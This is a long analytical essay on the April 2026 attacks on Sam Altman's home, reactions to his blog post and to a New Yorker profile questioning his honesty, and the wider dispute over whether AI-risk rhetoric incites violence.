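Some of the allegations fit well with a man who hates to disappoint people. Such a man might promise two people the same job, agree to Amodei's first demand with no plan for defending it, or let Y Combinator's partners think he would stay on as chairman. Each of these avoids an argument at the time but causes a worse one later. Pledging a fifth of the company's computing power to worried researchers could follow the same pattern, although the business need to keep valuable staff would be enough to explain it.

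Other episodes are harder to explain by a dislike of conflict. In the summer of 2017, according to the profile, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things," and he never sent the proof he later promised. Altman says he doesn't recall putting it quite that way. He had no quarrel to avoid in that meeting, and OpenAI stood to gain a great deal of money. A dislike of conflict also doesn't explain why someone would summon two colleagues and accuse them of plotting. Telling Amodei that a clause did not exist, while Amodei was pointing at it, would only prolong the argument.

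Altman also fought openly when he thought enough was at stake. In the post he says he is proud of refusing to give Musk control of OpenAI. After his firing he turned his house into what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", and he told The New Yorker that his phone records showed more than 12 hours of calls a day. People can dread confrontation and still fight for their jobs, so this doesn't refute conflict aversion as an explanation, but it limits how much of his career that explanation can cover.

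The unnamed board member had already described two traits in Altman. The first, "a strong desire to please people", is close to Altman's own account of himself. The second was "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the possible consequences of deceiving someone. Altman addresses only the first. The board member thought the combination almost unheard of, but Thezvi considers it an extreme form of a common habit of saying whatever keeps everyone cheerful and cooperative.

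Altman may instead believe what he says at the time. Sue Yoon, a former board member who spoke on the record, described him as able to convince himself of his own shifting sales pitches, to the point of "fecklessness". Farrow leans toward this view too. If they are right, "liar" is often the wrong word, because lying requires knowing that a statement is false. But his sincerity would not have helped the board much. Directors who have to decide whether a powerful AI model is safe need accurate information from the chief executive, and a false assurance misleads them just as badly when he believes it.

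Altman told the New Yorker he had changed, or partly changed. One prominent investor who had given him the benefit of the doubt in 2023 told Farrow that Altman evidently hadn't been "taken out behind the woodshed" since, meaning nobody had disciplined him enough to change the habit. Microsoft's complaints are recent, which supports the investor's view, but they come from one side of an ongoing contract dispute.

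### How readers judged the profile

Gruber found the profile "meticulously researched and sourced". He thought it drew no firm conclusion about whether Altman is generally honest, though his own view was that Altman is "not a man of great integrity". Gruber had known one of the people it quotes, the programmer Aaron Swartz, who was in Y Combinator's first group of founders with Altman. Swartz had warned friends that Altman could "never be trusted", and Gruber gave this weight because he had never known Swartz to lie. But the warning comes secondhand from those friends, and Swartz, who died in 2013, can't explain what he based it on.

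Thezvi judged the profile mostly fair, but he placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism and found some of its framing more of a "gotcha" than he liked. He found the reporting on Altman's break with Musk consistent with Altman's version and inconsistent with Musk's. Pixel Envy called the article "carefully adjudicated" and remarked on how often Altman could not remember episodes he was asked about. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the AI critic Gary Marcus used the profile to argue for outside review of Altman's decisions.

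In *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, the blogger Manton Reece, who had written in Altman's defence the year before, called the profile a rehash of the old "not consistently candid" case that focused on "personality quirks and office drama" rather than what AI is doing to the economy. He has a point about novelty. Thezvi also skipped long stretches of the profile because he had covered them before, and wrote that Altman's lying was "not news". But the profile did add new information, such as the missing WilmerHale report, Amodei's account of the merger provision and the figures for the superalignment team.

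The OpenAI employee who posts as roon objected to a narrower point. The New Yorker profile had described the company dissolving its safety teams. In reply, roon, who works on alignment there, said that the alignment team still exists and is one of OpenAI's largest and best-equipped research programmes, and that teams dissolve more often because of the people in them than because of their purpose. Thezvi quoted the reply and accepted that OpenAI does real alignment work. The reply corrects any impression that this work had stopped, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept its 2023 promise.

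Farrow and Marantz say they have no decisive proof. Marantz told Remnick that if the memos had held one simple, damning fact, "we would've known about it long before this". The case depends on many examples taken together, which leaves it open to doubt. Sutskever was collecting examples to persuade a board, and anyone who searched years of a busy executive's messages for contradictions would find some. The case is stronger because people in different jobs, at OpenAI, Microsoft and perhaps Y Combinator, describe much the same habit. Farrow said he came away "not thinking of Sam Altman as a villain".

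Reece had written his criticism before the attack and then decided not to publish it. He changed his mind after reading Altman's post.

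## Praise for the post, and the charge that it blamed journalists

Reece published his criticism of the profile on 14 April and concluded, "The rhetoric around AI is too extreme." By then he believed that gunfire had struck Altman's house, although no public evidence shows that a bullet hit it. His reaction was probably close to the one Altman wanted. Other readers of Altman's post thought he was blaming two journalists for the firebomb attack.

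### The case for the post

A chief executive whose home has just been attacked can condemn violence, thank the police and say no more, as OpenAI did on the Monday. Its statement conceded nothing and would be hard to object to. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a spokesperson said, "There is no place in our democracy for violence against anyone," regardless of which AI lab they worked for or which side of the debate they were on.

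On the Friday, within a day of the attack, Altman told people who are frightened of AI that their fear was justified. He wrote that much of the criticism of his industry came from "sincere concern" about what was at stake, and that technology "isn't always good for everyone". He also apologised to people he had hurt. Someone in his position might easily have felt that the attack excused him, at least for a while, from saying any of this.

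In the post, Altman treated people who warn about AI as having a point, though he could have used the attack to discredit them all. Some Silicon Valley figures did accuse AI's critics of inspiring violence, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The only piece of writing Altman singled out was the profile.

Thezvi, who had spent the previous week going through the profile's allegations in detail, offered Altman his "deepest sympathies" and said he had no idea how he himself would react to such an attack. He judged most of the post "better than one can reasonably expect" in the circumstances. He was glad that Altman had admitted handling the old board badly, and called this "as much admission as we were ever going to get".

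This praise comes from a critic, and thezvi was comparing the post with Altman's other public statements on AI, which he rates poorly. He also had a serious complaint about its substance. Altman wrote that things "will not all go well" without acknowledging that they might go wrong in a way nobody could recover from, which thezvi called "cheap talk" and irresponsible.

TechRadar was less enthusiastic. Its reporter wrote that Altman "mixed grievance with confession", which is accurate, and that he presented himself as "both fallible and indispensable", which goes a bit beyond the text. Altman calls himself flawed and places himself at the centre of a complex situation, but he never claims that nobody else could do the job. The reporter also found the closing line about fewer explosions "almost glib in context". It does read like a joke, but that may be excusable from someone who had been up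 since before four in the morning and was joking about his own house.

Some of Altman's defenders said outright what he had only hinted at. Kelly Sims, in a remark quoted by thezvi, wrote that it "has consequences" to string together "quarter-truths" taken "exclusively from someone's bitter competitors". This charge is much harsher than Altman's because it says the profile was both misleading and damaging. "Exclusively" is wrong, since Farrow and Marantz's sources included a former OpenAI board member speaking on the record and executives at Microsoft, an OpenAI backer. The Decoder points out that many of the most critical details came from Altman himself, including his admission that his "vibes" didn't match traditional thinking about AI safety.

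Thezvi made an allowance for Altman that he wouldn't make for Sims. That seems right, because Altman was writing about his own family in the hours after an attack, while anyone commenting from a distance had time to check who the sources were.

### "The facts are incendiary"

The main objection to the post concerns its few lines about the profile, which come straight after the passage on the firebomb. Mother Jones (2026) said Altman had suggested that the investigation caused the attack, and called this an "unsubstantiated implication". TechRadar wrote that he "made clear that he saw a connection". Wright's newsletter essay *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026) also says that he "suggested a causal link". Altman stops short of claiming that link, but so many readers inferred it that he can hardly complain of being misread.

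If the profile was accurate, the implication was unfair to the journalists. They had spent 18 months establishing what happened at a company that says it is building the most consequential technology in history, and within a week its chief executive mentioned their work alongside an attempt to burn down his house. One reader on Hacker News, in the thread mirrored by frontpage, summed up Altman's message as "stop writing critical articles about me because it will cause more violence". Another accused him of treating criticism as "tantamount to calls to violence".

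Both readers went further than the post does. Altman didn't ask The New Yorker to withdraw or change anything, and he ended by welcoming good-faith criticism. But the post still has some effect, because a reporter working on a critical article about an AI executive now has to consider that somebody may attack the executive, who may then bring up the article. A well-known writer at a large magazine can accept that risk more easily than a freelancer can.

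Thezvi objected that the profile was, as far as he could tell, fair and accurate, so if it was inflammatory, then "the facts are incendiary". On this view, Altman's real complaint was that people had learned what his colleagues said about him. This is a good argument, but it depends on the profile's accuracy, and at least one of its quotations, Paul Graham's remark about lying, is in dispute. A profile can also arrange and illustrate true facts in a way that makes readers angrier than they need to be. Thezvi himself had disliked some of the profile's framing a week earlier.

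Readers on Hacker News also disagreed about this. One thought the profile was "fully neutral" and suggested that a man who finds a neutral account of his actions incendiary should reconsider his actions. Another, more sympathetic to Altman, thought the magazine's animated illustration of him was "over the top", though that is compatible with the text being neutral.

Stranger Than's *The world needs adversarial journalism now more than ever* raises a further difficulty for Altman. Farrow and Marantz had also found no evidence for the homophobic smears that Musk's intermediaries were spreading about Altman. Stranger Than argues that if the press drops hard reporting "to avoid being called incendiary", the public is left with only the smears. The profile Altman complained about was therefore also the most prominent article to clear him of the ugliest rumours about him. If words about Altman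 can put him in danger, those rumours seem at least as likely to do so as an account of a boardroom dispute, and the profile made them less believable.

The same newsletter condemns the attack and defends the reporters with equal force, and presents the two positions as compatible. Nearly every critic of the post took that position. The argument was over whether Altman had been fair to the journalists, and someone can feel very sorry for him and still think he was unfair to them.

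Mother Jones overstated its case at one point. Altman had asked for less heated "rhetoric and tactics", and the magazine took "tactics" as a sign that he considers reports like the profile intentionally dishonest and a cause of violence. The word more obviously refers to the firebomb attack that the post was about. The article also discusses OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the risk of domestic surveillance, which are reasons to worry about the company but are not relevant to whether Altman wronged two reporters.

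A writer who posts on X as Tenobrus, and whom thezvi quotes with approval, objected more generally to the term "stochastic terrorism". This is the idea that hostile public speech makes it likely that some unknown person will turn violent, even if the speaker never calls for violence. Tenobrus calls the term unfalsifiable, says politicians of both parties have misused it, and rejects its use against "journalists who wrote negative things" about Altman. Altman didn't use the phrase, but he expressed a similar worry about "the power of words and narratives".

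Tenobrus is right that the accusation is easy to make and hard to refute, because no writer can prove that an article had no effect on any of its readers. But "unfalsifiable" is too strong for a single crime with a known suspect, since investigators can find out what the accused man read and wrote.

Thezvi directed his angriest words about the press at a different publication, the San Francisco Standard. When it reported the gunfire of 12 April as an apparent second attack, the Standard printed Altman's address and a photograph of the outside of the house. Thezvi put this under a heading that called it the most irresponsible reaction of all. He also worried that coverage of the Molotov cocktail, including details about the home, had helped bring on the second incident. The Standard's report can't have caused the gunfire, because it was published afterward.

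His complaint is still useful for thinking about the profile. Unlike a published address, which a would-be attacker can use immediately, a former board member's opinion of someone's honesty gives an attacker at most another reason to dislike that person. A reader can believe that journalism sometimes puts people in danger and still think the profile is a poor example of it.

### What Altman took back

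The journalist Shakeel Hashim challenged Altman on X over what he had written about the profile. Altman conceded that "incendiary" was a "bad word choice" after a "tough day", according to The Decoder. He must have replied quickly, because The Decoder wrote in the same report that there was still no information about who had carried out the attack or why, and prosecutors announced charges on the Monday.

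Thezvi fully accepted the excuse and said he very much appreciated the retraction, but he still criticised the passage because it had "importantly missed the mark". He evidently didn't think that retracting one word had fixed the problem.

Altman withdrew his description of the article's tone but not the suggestion that the article had increased the danger to him. Without the withdrawn word, the post still includes the reference to the article, the warning that it had made things more dangerous for him, and his second thoughts about the power of words.

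The part Altman kept, that the reporters endangered his husband and child, is arguably worse for them than being called inflammatory, which people who write critical profiles must be used to. In published reports, he has not said that Farrow and Marantz did nothing wrong.

However, Altman's position became easier to defend once he retracted "incendiary," the word he had used to criticize the writing itself. Without it, the danger in the passage could come entirely from the timing, and a fair article can appear at a bad time. Wright draws the distinction Altman needed. He thinks nobody, including The New Yorker, is morally responsible when a reader is provoked into doing something the writer never encouraged, and that holding writers legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. But he also thinks it is legitimate, and sometimes healthy, to argue that certain kinds of speech make terrible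 acts more likely, partly because conscientious people can then choose their words better.

On this reading, Altman was making a causal claim that involved journalists, not accusing them of anything. That is a respectable claim, though he had almost no evidence for it on the Friday. The reading is also a generous one. Someone who wanted to make Wright's distinction could easily have added a sentence saying that the magazine had every right to publish.

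The correction also reached fewer people than the original. Altman published "incendiary" in a widely reported blog post and withdrew it in a reply on X. TheWrap used the word in a headline that also mentioned the Molotov cocktail. Information Age, an Australian outlet, used it in the headline *Sam Altman’s home attacked twice after ‘incendiary’ article*, and also reported that someone had fired a gun towards the home on the Sunday. The article did come out before at least the firebombing, but a reader who saw only that headline would think an inflammatory article had led to two attacks. Wright was still quoting the word on 18 April. None of these outlets did anything unusual, since Altman had written it. Only he could have changed the sentence in the post itself, and no outlet reported that he did.

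### No public answer from the reporters

Farrow, Marantz and The New Yorker do not seem to have replied publicly to the post. Two interviews that came out in the following days were not replies to it, though they might look like replies.

Farrow spoke to The Verge before he and the host knew the full extent of the attacks. The host added an introduction calling the violence unacceptable but saying that plenty about Altman was still "fair game for rigorous reporting". In the interview, Farrow called the profile "very fair and even generous" to Altman and said it contained little "got you" material. His comments are relevant to whether the profile was incendiary, but he was describing his own work and wasn't answering Altman's complaint about it.

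The other interview was a podcast released on 14 April by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Its description, in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, lists possible fraud, safety problems at OpenAI and Altman's dealings in the Gulf as subjects. It ends with the question of whether any legal issue could stop the company or change its course. The description doesn't mention the attack or the post.

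The reporters had good reasons to stay quiet. Altman had already taken back the word that insulted them most. Replying would also have meant arguing with a firebombing victim about who was to blame for the attack, the same week prosecutors charged a suspect.

### Distrust on Hacker News

Y Combinator, the firm Altman used to lead, runs Hacker News, whose users are mostly programmers and people who work at technology companies. Someone submitted the post late on the Friday, and the mirrored copy of the thread dates from about an hour later, when it had 119 points. Such threads are not a sample of the public, or even a good sample of the forum, because people who feel strongly comment first and a few of them comment repeatedly. The thread is useful for the arguments in it, but not for estimating how many people held them.

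Most of the early commenters didn't believe Altman. One found his "humble guy" attitude "extremely inauthentic". A user called tyre argued that the humility was "performative" and necessary, because sympathy would give Altman time to gather more power while trust in him was falling. Tyre advised people to read the post as Altman would, asking "how can I use this?", rather than ask how they would feel in his place.

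No post could have counted against Tyre's theory, since a cold one would have shown a lack of feeling and the warm one Altman wrote was explained as calculation. Tyre may still be right about Altman's motives. The profile had given readers a lot of testimony that Altman says what his listeners want to hear, and anyone who accepted it had reason to discount a humble blog post. But that reason comes from the profile, and the post itself adds no evidence either way.

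Another user asked which part was disingenuous. The reply was that Altman claimed to care about AI's harms while continuing to build it and seeking military contracts. Others cited a report from earlier that day that OpenAI was backing a bill to limit AI companies' liability for mass deaths. These complaints are about the company's conduct, and even if they are entirely justified, Altman could still have meant what he wrote at four in the morning.

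The best defence of the post in the thread came from a user called SpicyLemonZest, who thought it good for powerful chief executives to say that they shouldn't have too much power, "even and perhaps especially" when there is reason to think they don't believe it, because the statement makes it easier for everyone else to hold them to it. Tyre answered that the effect would be the opposite, because people who trust a man not to want power will see less need for laws that restrain him. Either could happen, depending largely on whether anybody quotes the post back to Altman when a law is under discussion.

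The photograph of Altman's husband and child drew some of the nastiest comments. One user accused him of using his child as a shield, a trick the user associated with Elon Musk, and another compared the picture to a "baby on board" sticker. Someone wondered why anybody who distrusted Altman would believe the baby was real. Other users replied that living with your family isn't using them as a shield, and that a father might simply not want his child murdered. The user who disliked the magazine's artwork said the picture was there to remind people that a chief executive they hate is also a person with a family, and that setting fire to his house could kill them. That user was unwilling to say that the profile had caused the attack.

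Journalists also commented on the photograph's purpose, in milder terms. The Next Web (2026) described it as a deliberate departure from Altman's usual privacy, intended to humanise him, and Mother Jones described it as an apparent attempt to soften his appeal. Altman was open about wanting to affect his image, since he said in the post that he was publishing the picture to change how a possible attacker would see him.

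One commenter, amid some abuse, made a more reasonable version of the complaint, saying that Altman wrote a little about his family and then used that as a platform for "personal PR". A post with only the photograph and the plea would have been hard to criticise, but Altman also covered his beliefs about AI, his company's achievements and his pride in standing up to Musk, shortly before a trial against him. He may have put all of it in one post because it was all on his mind that night. Still, it isn't cynical to notice that readers who came to the post out of sympathy also got the case for OpenAI.

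Some of the suspicion in the thread had no basis. Two users suggested that Altman had staged the attack himself. One of them also claimed that he had got the thread removed from the front page. Another user said it had dropped because the site automatically demotes discussions with more comments than points, which tend to be fights. A moderator then apparently restored it to the front page, at number two. A few people approved of the firebombing or hoped for better aim next time. Others were appalled, and one wrote that they hadn't thought the site needed an explicit rule against calls for violence.

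Another complaint was about Altman's own statements and had little to do with the profile. A commenter contrasted his message that his product could destroy humanity and he would build it anyway with his message that he was a humble man who wanted everybody to live in peace. Platformer listed some of the alarming things Altman had said, including his 2025 comparison of building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project.

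## Who should lower the rhetoric, and what that would mean

Altman asked for people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" but did not specify who should change what. Within days, a White House adviser and an OpenAI executive blamed people who warn of extinction, while several journalists replied that the AI companies had themselves frightened the public. Many of those who fear extinction condemned the attack and said they would keep warning about the risk, though one also told his own side to stop calling people murderers.

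### The case against people who warn of extinction

Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X on Sunday 12 April that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Feiner's *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* quotes more of the message, in which Krishnan said it wasn't enough for them to condemn the attack and called it "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'". This slightly misquotes the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

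The next day, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins asked the country to reflect on "the often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. She named no group, so her remark could apply to a chief executive who predicts mass unemployment as easily as to a campaigner. She also used the word "incendiary", which Altman had just taken back.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". According to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, Lehane complained about two extremes: people who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolours in a beachside home, and "the doomers", who he said have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He thought AI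 companies should do much better at explaining why AI will be good for people and their families, which would change OpenAI's advertising more than its conduct.

Lehane added that people had predicted "extreme things" that hadn't happened. Angelo supports this with a study of 6,000 executives, the vast majority of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations. This is a fair point against forecasts that office jobs were about to disappear, several of which came from AI executives. It has no bearing on forecasts of extinction, which concern much more powerful AI than companies were using at the time of the study.

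Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, made a better argument. He wrote on X that the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd" was "out of control", as quoted in *‘Existential risk’: AI Panic Getting Out of Hand*. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026) summarises his reasons. Ball said people in this movement call him and others like him murderers and traitors, and that he sees this pattern nowhere else. He said that when the movement's leaders condemn violence, it sounds like the "this is not financial advice" line people add to investment tips. He also thought arguments about extinction are prone to stirring up violence because people make them with such certainty.

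The point about certainty is the most useful of these. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance of catastrophe probably still has a future to protect, and has more reason to wonder whether they are wrong than someone who is sure that everyone will die soon. Ball also asks for things people can do without giving up their beliefs, such as saying how unsure they are and not calling opponents murderers.

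Krishnan's "logical outcome" argument is much weaker. The claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence doesn't imply that attacking a chief executive would help, unless the attack would stop it from being built, and both of the book's authors deny that it would. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) makes the charge more crudely, saying that "the AI doomers" have "begun visiting violence" on technology companies, though the attack it then describes is the alleged act of one man.

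Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, partly agreed with the critics. He told the Post that it wasn't appropriate to blame the AI safety community. But he also said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes "as justification for extreme action", so preventing radicalisation has to be a continuing effort. His view implies that the people giving the warnings should help with that effort.

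Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, went further, according to The AI Daily Brief. He argued that activism by non-experts now does little good, because experts are already discussing the risks, and that its harms now include outbreaks of violence. If campaigners followed this advice, the debate would be calmer but would involve far fewer people. However, legislators pay attention to voters, and experts had been discussing these risks for years with little legislation as a result.

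### Altman's own warnings

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, asked who had heated up the rhetoric in the first place. His main evidence was a blog post from 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman added that evolution would continue, and that if humans were no longer the fittest species, "we may go away".

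In 2023, Altman signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it too. On a podcast in 2025, Altman compared his work to the Manhattan Project and described scientists looking at their creation and asking, "what have we done?" He said maybe it was great and maybe it was bad. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) also cites Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

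Platformer concludes that the public's dislike of AI was "co-created by the people building the systems", not invented by journalists. Newton thinks the executives were being honest, and he mentions Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that the new risks are real. He therefore struggles to see what Altman's call to de-escalate could mean when chief executives are surer than ever that very powerful AI is a few years away and more of the public believes them. He thinks people who take the 2015 sentence seriously should be expected to "(non-violently) freak out".

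This is a strong reply to Krishnan. If a book title that predicts everyone's death incites violence, then so does OpenAI's chief executive when he calls his own product the most likely cause of human extinction. Altman's warning may even be more frightening, because listeners can't dismiss him as an outsider who doesn't understand the technology.

The reply works less well against Ball. Altman's old warnings were about a technology, included words like "probably" and "may", and didn't call anyone a murderer. He can consistently ask other people to speak the same way, whatever one thinks of the timing. Newton's charge that the request rings "hollow" therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's lobbying against AI laws, and less on what Altman had said about extinction.

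Newton wanted the companies to let the public "have a vote", but he didn't ask them to stop warning people. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, does want the executives to change how they talk. In July she wrote that industry leaders had often led the way in creating apocalyptic narratives about AI. She asked them to be open about the risks without "doomerism", and to base what they say on "facts and not fear".

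It is hard to state the facts about AI without frightening people, because one of those facts is that many of the field's leading researchers think extinction is possible. Abrams cites Amodei as a model, quoting an essay from the start of 2026 in which he asked for a "sober, fact-based" discussion. Newton quotes what appears to be the same essay as an example of alarm, because in it Amodei wrote, "Humanity needs to wake up." Both quotations are fair, because a sober essay about something alarming will still alarm readers.

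### Wright on the lack of a political outlet

Wright turned from rhetoric to Silicon Valley's politics, writing that if anyone was going to point fingers, some should point at its "self-serving tech libertarianism". His example was an episode of *All-In*, a podcast popular among technology investors. On it, the investor Brad Gerstner said that Anthropic's model Mythos "would wreak havoc" if released, praised the company for holding it back, and cited that decision as a sign of how little regulation AI needs.

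Wright was baffled that, after one company had avoided a disaster by its own choice, Gerstner was content to leave the next such choice to whoever runs the next company. The podcast's host disclosed that Gerstner's firm has stakes worth billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic. Wright's larger point was that a frightened person who sees rich people make self-serving arguments and win may decide they are shut out of ordinary politics. He saw no reason to think that Yudkowsky's arguments had done more than this impression to provoke the attacker.

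He acknowledged that he was speculating. His account is also complicated by some evidence that people could still get results through politics in the spring of 2026. Voters near St Louis had just voted out a whole slate of incumbents over a data centre, and Maine was about to become the first state to temporarily ban building them, according to Platformer. But these decisions were about land, noise and electricity. Someone who feared superintelligence would have had much less to vote for, since by Wright's account there was no meaningful federal regulation of AI.

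Aaron Zamost made a similar argument about listening in a New York Times opinion piece, *An Attack on Sam Altman Sends a Terrifying Message*. He wrote that a Molotov cocktail is "the absolute wrong way to send a message to tech", but "its leaders need to hear it anyway". This wording treats the firebomb as a message, which is presumably how the person who threw it wants it to be seen. Wright avoids this problem, because his reasons for opening up the politics of AI would be just as good if nobody had attacked anyone.

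### A warning and an accusation

Thezvi, who thinks it likely that AI will kill everyone, asked people on his own side to stop calling anyone a "murderer" or "evil", and above all a "mass murderer" or "child murderer". He also asked them to stop saying "what did you expect", claiming that the AI companies "brought this on themselves", or describing violence as the "inevitable result" of nobody stopping the companies. He wrote that people should drop all of this language even if they believe it is accurate.

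Thezvi's list of acceptable statements is more substantive. He would let people say that creating minds more powerful than humans is an existential threat, and give their own estimate of the probability of disaster. They could say "if X, then Y" when they think Y is very likely given X, which he suggests means above 90%. He would also let people call Mythos a "weapon of mass destruction". That label seems out of place because it is meant to shock, and it invites listeners to wonder what they should do about the people who made the weapon. He did say he could be persuaded to drop individual phrases.

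Two sentences show how the various camps differ:

- "If anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die."
- "The people building superintelligence are mass murderers."

Krishnan objected to the warning itself, which he named as the source of the attack. So did Shoshana Weissmann, whom thezvi quotes as writing that people "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to the violence and had to stop. As thezvi points out, she didn't argue about whether the idea is true. Ball objects mainly to the accusation, though he would presumably also want "will die" changed to "could die". Newton could hardly object to the warning, since his case rests on Altman having said much the same. Thezvi thinks it is acceptable for anyone who believes the warning to give it, but objects to the accusation no matter who makes it.

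One of thezvi's readers thought his distinction was artificial. The reader wrote that drunk drivers go to prison for unintended deaths because those deaths were foreseeable, and asked why people shouldn't blame the companies if the warning is true and the companies know it.

Critics can blame the people who build AI, but "murderer" is the wrong word for them. Murder normally requires an intention to kill or something close to it, and most people who build AI believe that it will turn out well. "Reckless" is closer to what a critic of the companies thinks, and it leaves room for the reply that the risk is smaller than the critic believes or worth taking. The warning and the accusation also point listeners toward different actions. Someone who believes the warning wants AI development to stop, which a law could achieve, while someone who believes the accusation sees particular people as killers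 who are still free.

Some people who want AI to advance faster also call their opponents murderers, according to thezvi, because they believe AI will cure diseases and any delay will let people die. The AI critic Gary Marcus said that week that an investor had called for violence against him. A rule against this language would have to cover both sides, but few of the people who asked for calm in April mentioned the side that wants faster progress.

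Such a rule is harder to apply to journalism. The unnamed board member's remark in the profile about a "sociopathic lack of concern" is very personal. But Altman's honesty bears on whether he should run OpenAI, and the reporters printed the remark as testimony next to his own account. They could still print it under a ban on calling people murderers, but not under a ban on personal criticism.

### What "de-escalate" can ask for

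Nearly everyone with a public role in the debate already rejected violence. On the day of the attack, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, issued *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), in which Anthony Aguirre called the attack a "despicable and utterly indefensible act". PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI models, said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and wished Altman and his family safety and peace. The accused man had posted in PauseAI's public forum, but the group's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he never had a role in the organization.

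Some people refused to believe these condemnations. Thezvi collected posts on X which said that anyone who truly expected extinction would be violent, and that those who weren't must be cowards or liars. One person asked Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*), why she didn't bomb a data centre. Another wrote that if Altman really was going to kill children, "it makes sense to try to hurt him", and that people therefore had to choose between calling the attack insane and calling it sensible.

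Many of these posters meant to mock, but the challenge deserves an answer because a frightened 20-year-old could sincerely ask himself the same question. Soares replied that high stakes "don't transform bad strategies into good ones". He also argued that killing for a cause makes it harder for political leaders to support that cause, because they would feel like cowards who had given in to terrorists.

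Yudkowsky wrote a longer response, which thezvi recommended. He thinks superintelligence would kill people everywhere, no matter which country built it, so preventing it requires stopping everyone. He argues that hurting one executive or closing one company wouldn't do this, because the researchers would move to other firms, those firms would buy the chips, and the world would end slightly later. In his view, only international law that states are prepared to enforce could stop every company at once.

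Critics have accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence himself, because he wrote in Time in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike. He replies that when a state's force works as it should, people can predict it and avoid it by following the law, whereas nobody can predict or avoid a stranger who turns up at night with a bottle of petrol. Most people accept this distinction when they support laws that the police enforce, although an air strike is an unusually alarming form of enforcement.

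A poster called XLR8Harder raised a better objection: thinking violence wouldn't work is different from not wanting it. Thezvi considers this an unfair test. He says almost everybody agrees that firebombing a home is immoral, so people spend their time on the part that isn't obvious. He's probably right about why they do it. The argument that violence wouldn't work may also be more useful with a potential attacker, who has presumably already rejected the moral argument. But the wider public needs to hear the moral argument as well, and it's easy to include.

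Yudkowsky tells frightened people to put their hopes in law, but they will do so only if they think a law is possible, and he can't control that. Wright's complaint matters most here, because a company that opposes each proposed law without supporting a serious alternative weakens the best practical argument its defenders have against violence.

When Altman asked for the rhetoric to be lowered, he can't reasonably have been asking people to be less afraid, because he had written a few paragraphs earlier that fear of AI was "justified". He had also described the danger as possibly the greatest humanity faces, so he can't have thought that saying so was irresponsible. That leaves a fairly modest request. Besides not attacking anyone, people can stop describing their opponents as killers, admit how uncertain their forecasts are, and mention lawful things to do about the danger whenever they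 describe it. They can do all of this without saying that the risk is smaller than they believe.

Thezvi agreed that everyone wants fewer explosions, but worried that calls to de-escalate could easily turn into calls to ignore the risks or "shut down criticism". Krishnan's message shows that this worry had some basis. Altman could have prevented much of this by adding a sentence saying that warnings of extinction, including his own, were still legitimate.

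### What people said afterwards

An early test of OpenAI's own tone was a staff memo from Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer, which Platformer reported on Monday 13 April. Dresser wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear", on restricting AI and on leaving control of it to a few elites. She also accused Anthropic of inflating its annualised revenue by $8 billion. Platformer explained that the two companies count their cloud partners' share of sales differently, and that accounting rules allow both methods.

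Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, was writing to her own staff, and a rude memo about a competitor is far less serious than a firebombing. But she was describing fear as a rival's sales pitch just after Altman had told the public that fear of AI was justified. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said its leaders should "stop caricaturing Anthropic". He thought the caricatures encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety. If Altman's call to "de-escalate the rhetoric" was addressed to the industry, as The Decoder had read it, it should have covered memos like Dresser's.

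When Altman withdrew the word "incendiary", he wrote that he wished he hadn't used it, according to Feiner. OpenAI later published a set of principles under his name, and a TechRadar writer noticed that they mention AGI only a few times in passing and focus more on making AI widely available. Eleven months earlier, Altman had written on his blog that "we are past the event horizon", meaning the point of no return. The newer document is less dramatic, which could be a response to the events of April, but a company trying to sell AI to ordinary businesses would have reason to write that way anyway.

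Lehane's emphasis also shifted. In April he had wanted the industry to explain AI's benefits better. In May he told Axios that bad politics could crush the AI companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they create, much as Alaska shares its oil and gas revenue with residents (*Reimagining government + business + AI*, 2026). Sharing wealth is closer to what the industry's critics had been asking for, although it would give people money rather than a say. He also suggested that government and the AI companies had become so dependent on each other that managing them might take a new public-private hybrid.

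PauseAI addressed XLR8Harder's objection in a follow-up, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. The group said it avoids personal attacks because it believes they are unethical, not for tactical reasons. It also rejected the label "doomers" on the grounds that a pause is achievable. It didn't soften its message about extinction, and it quoted Altman's remark that getting AI wrong could mean "lights out for all of us".

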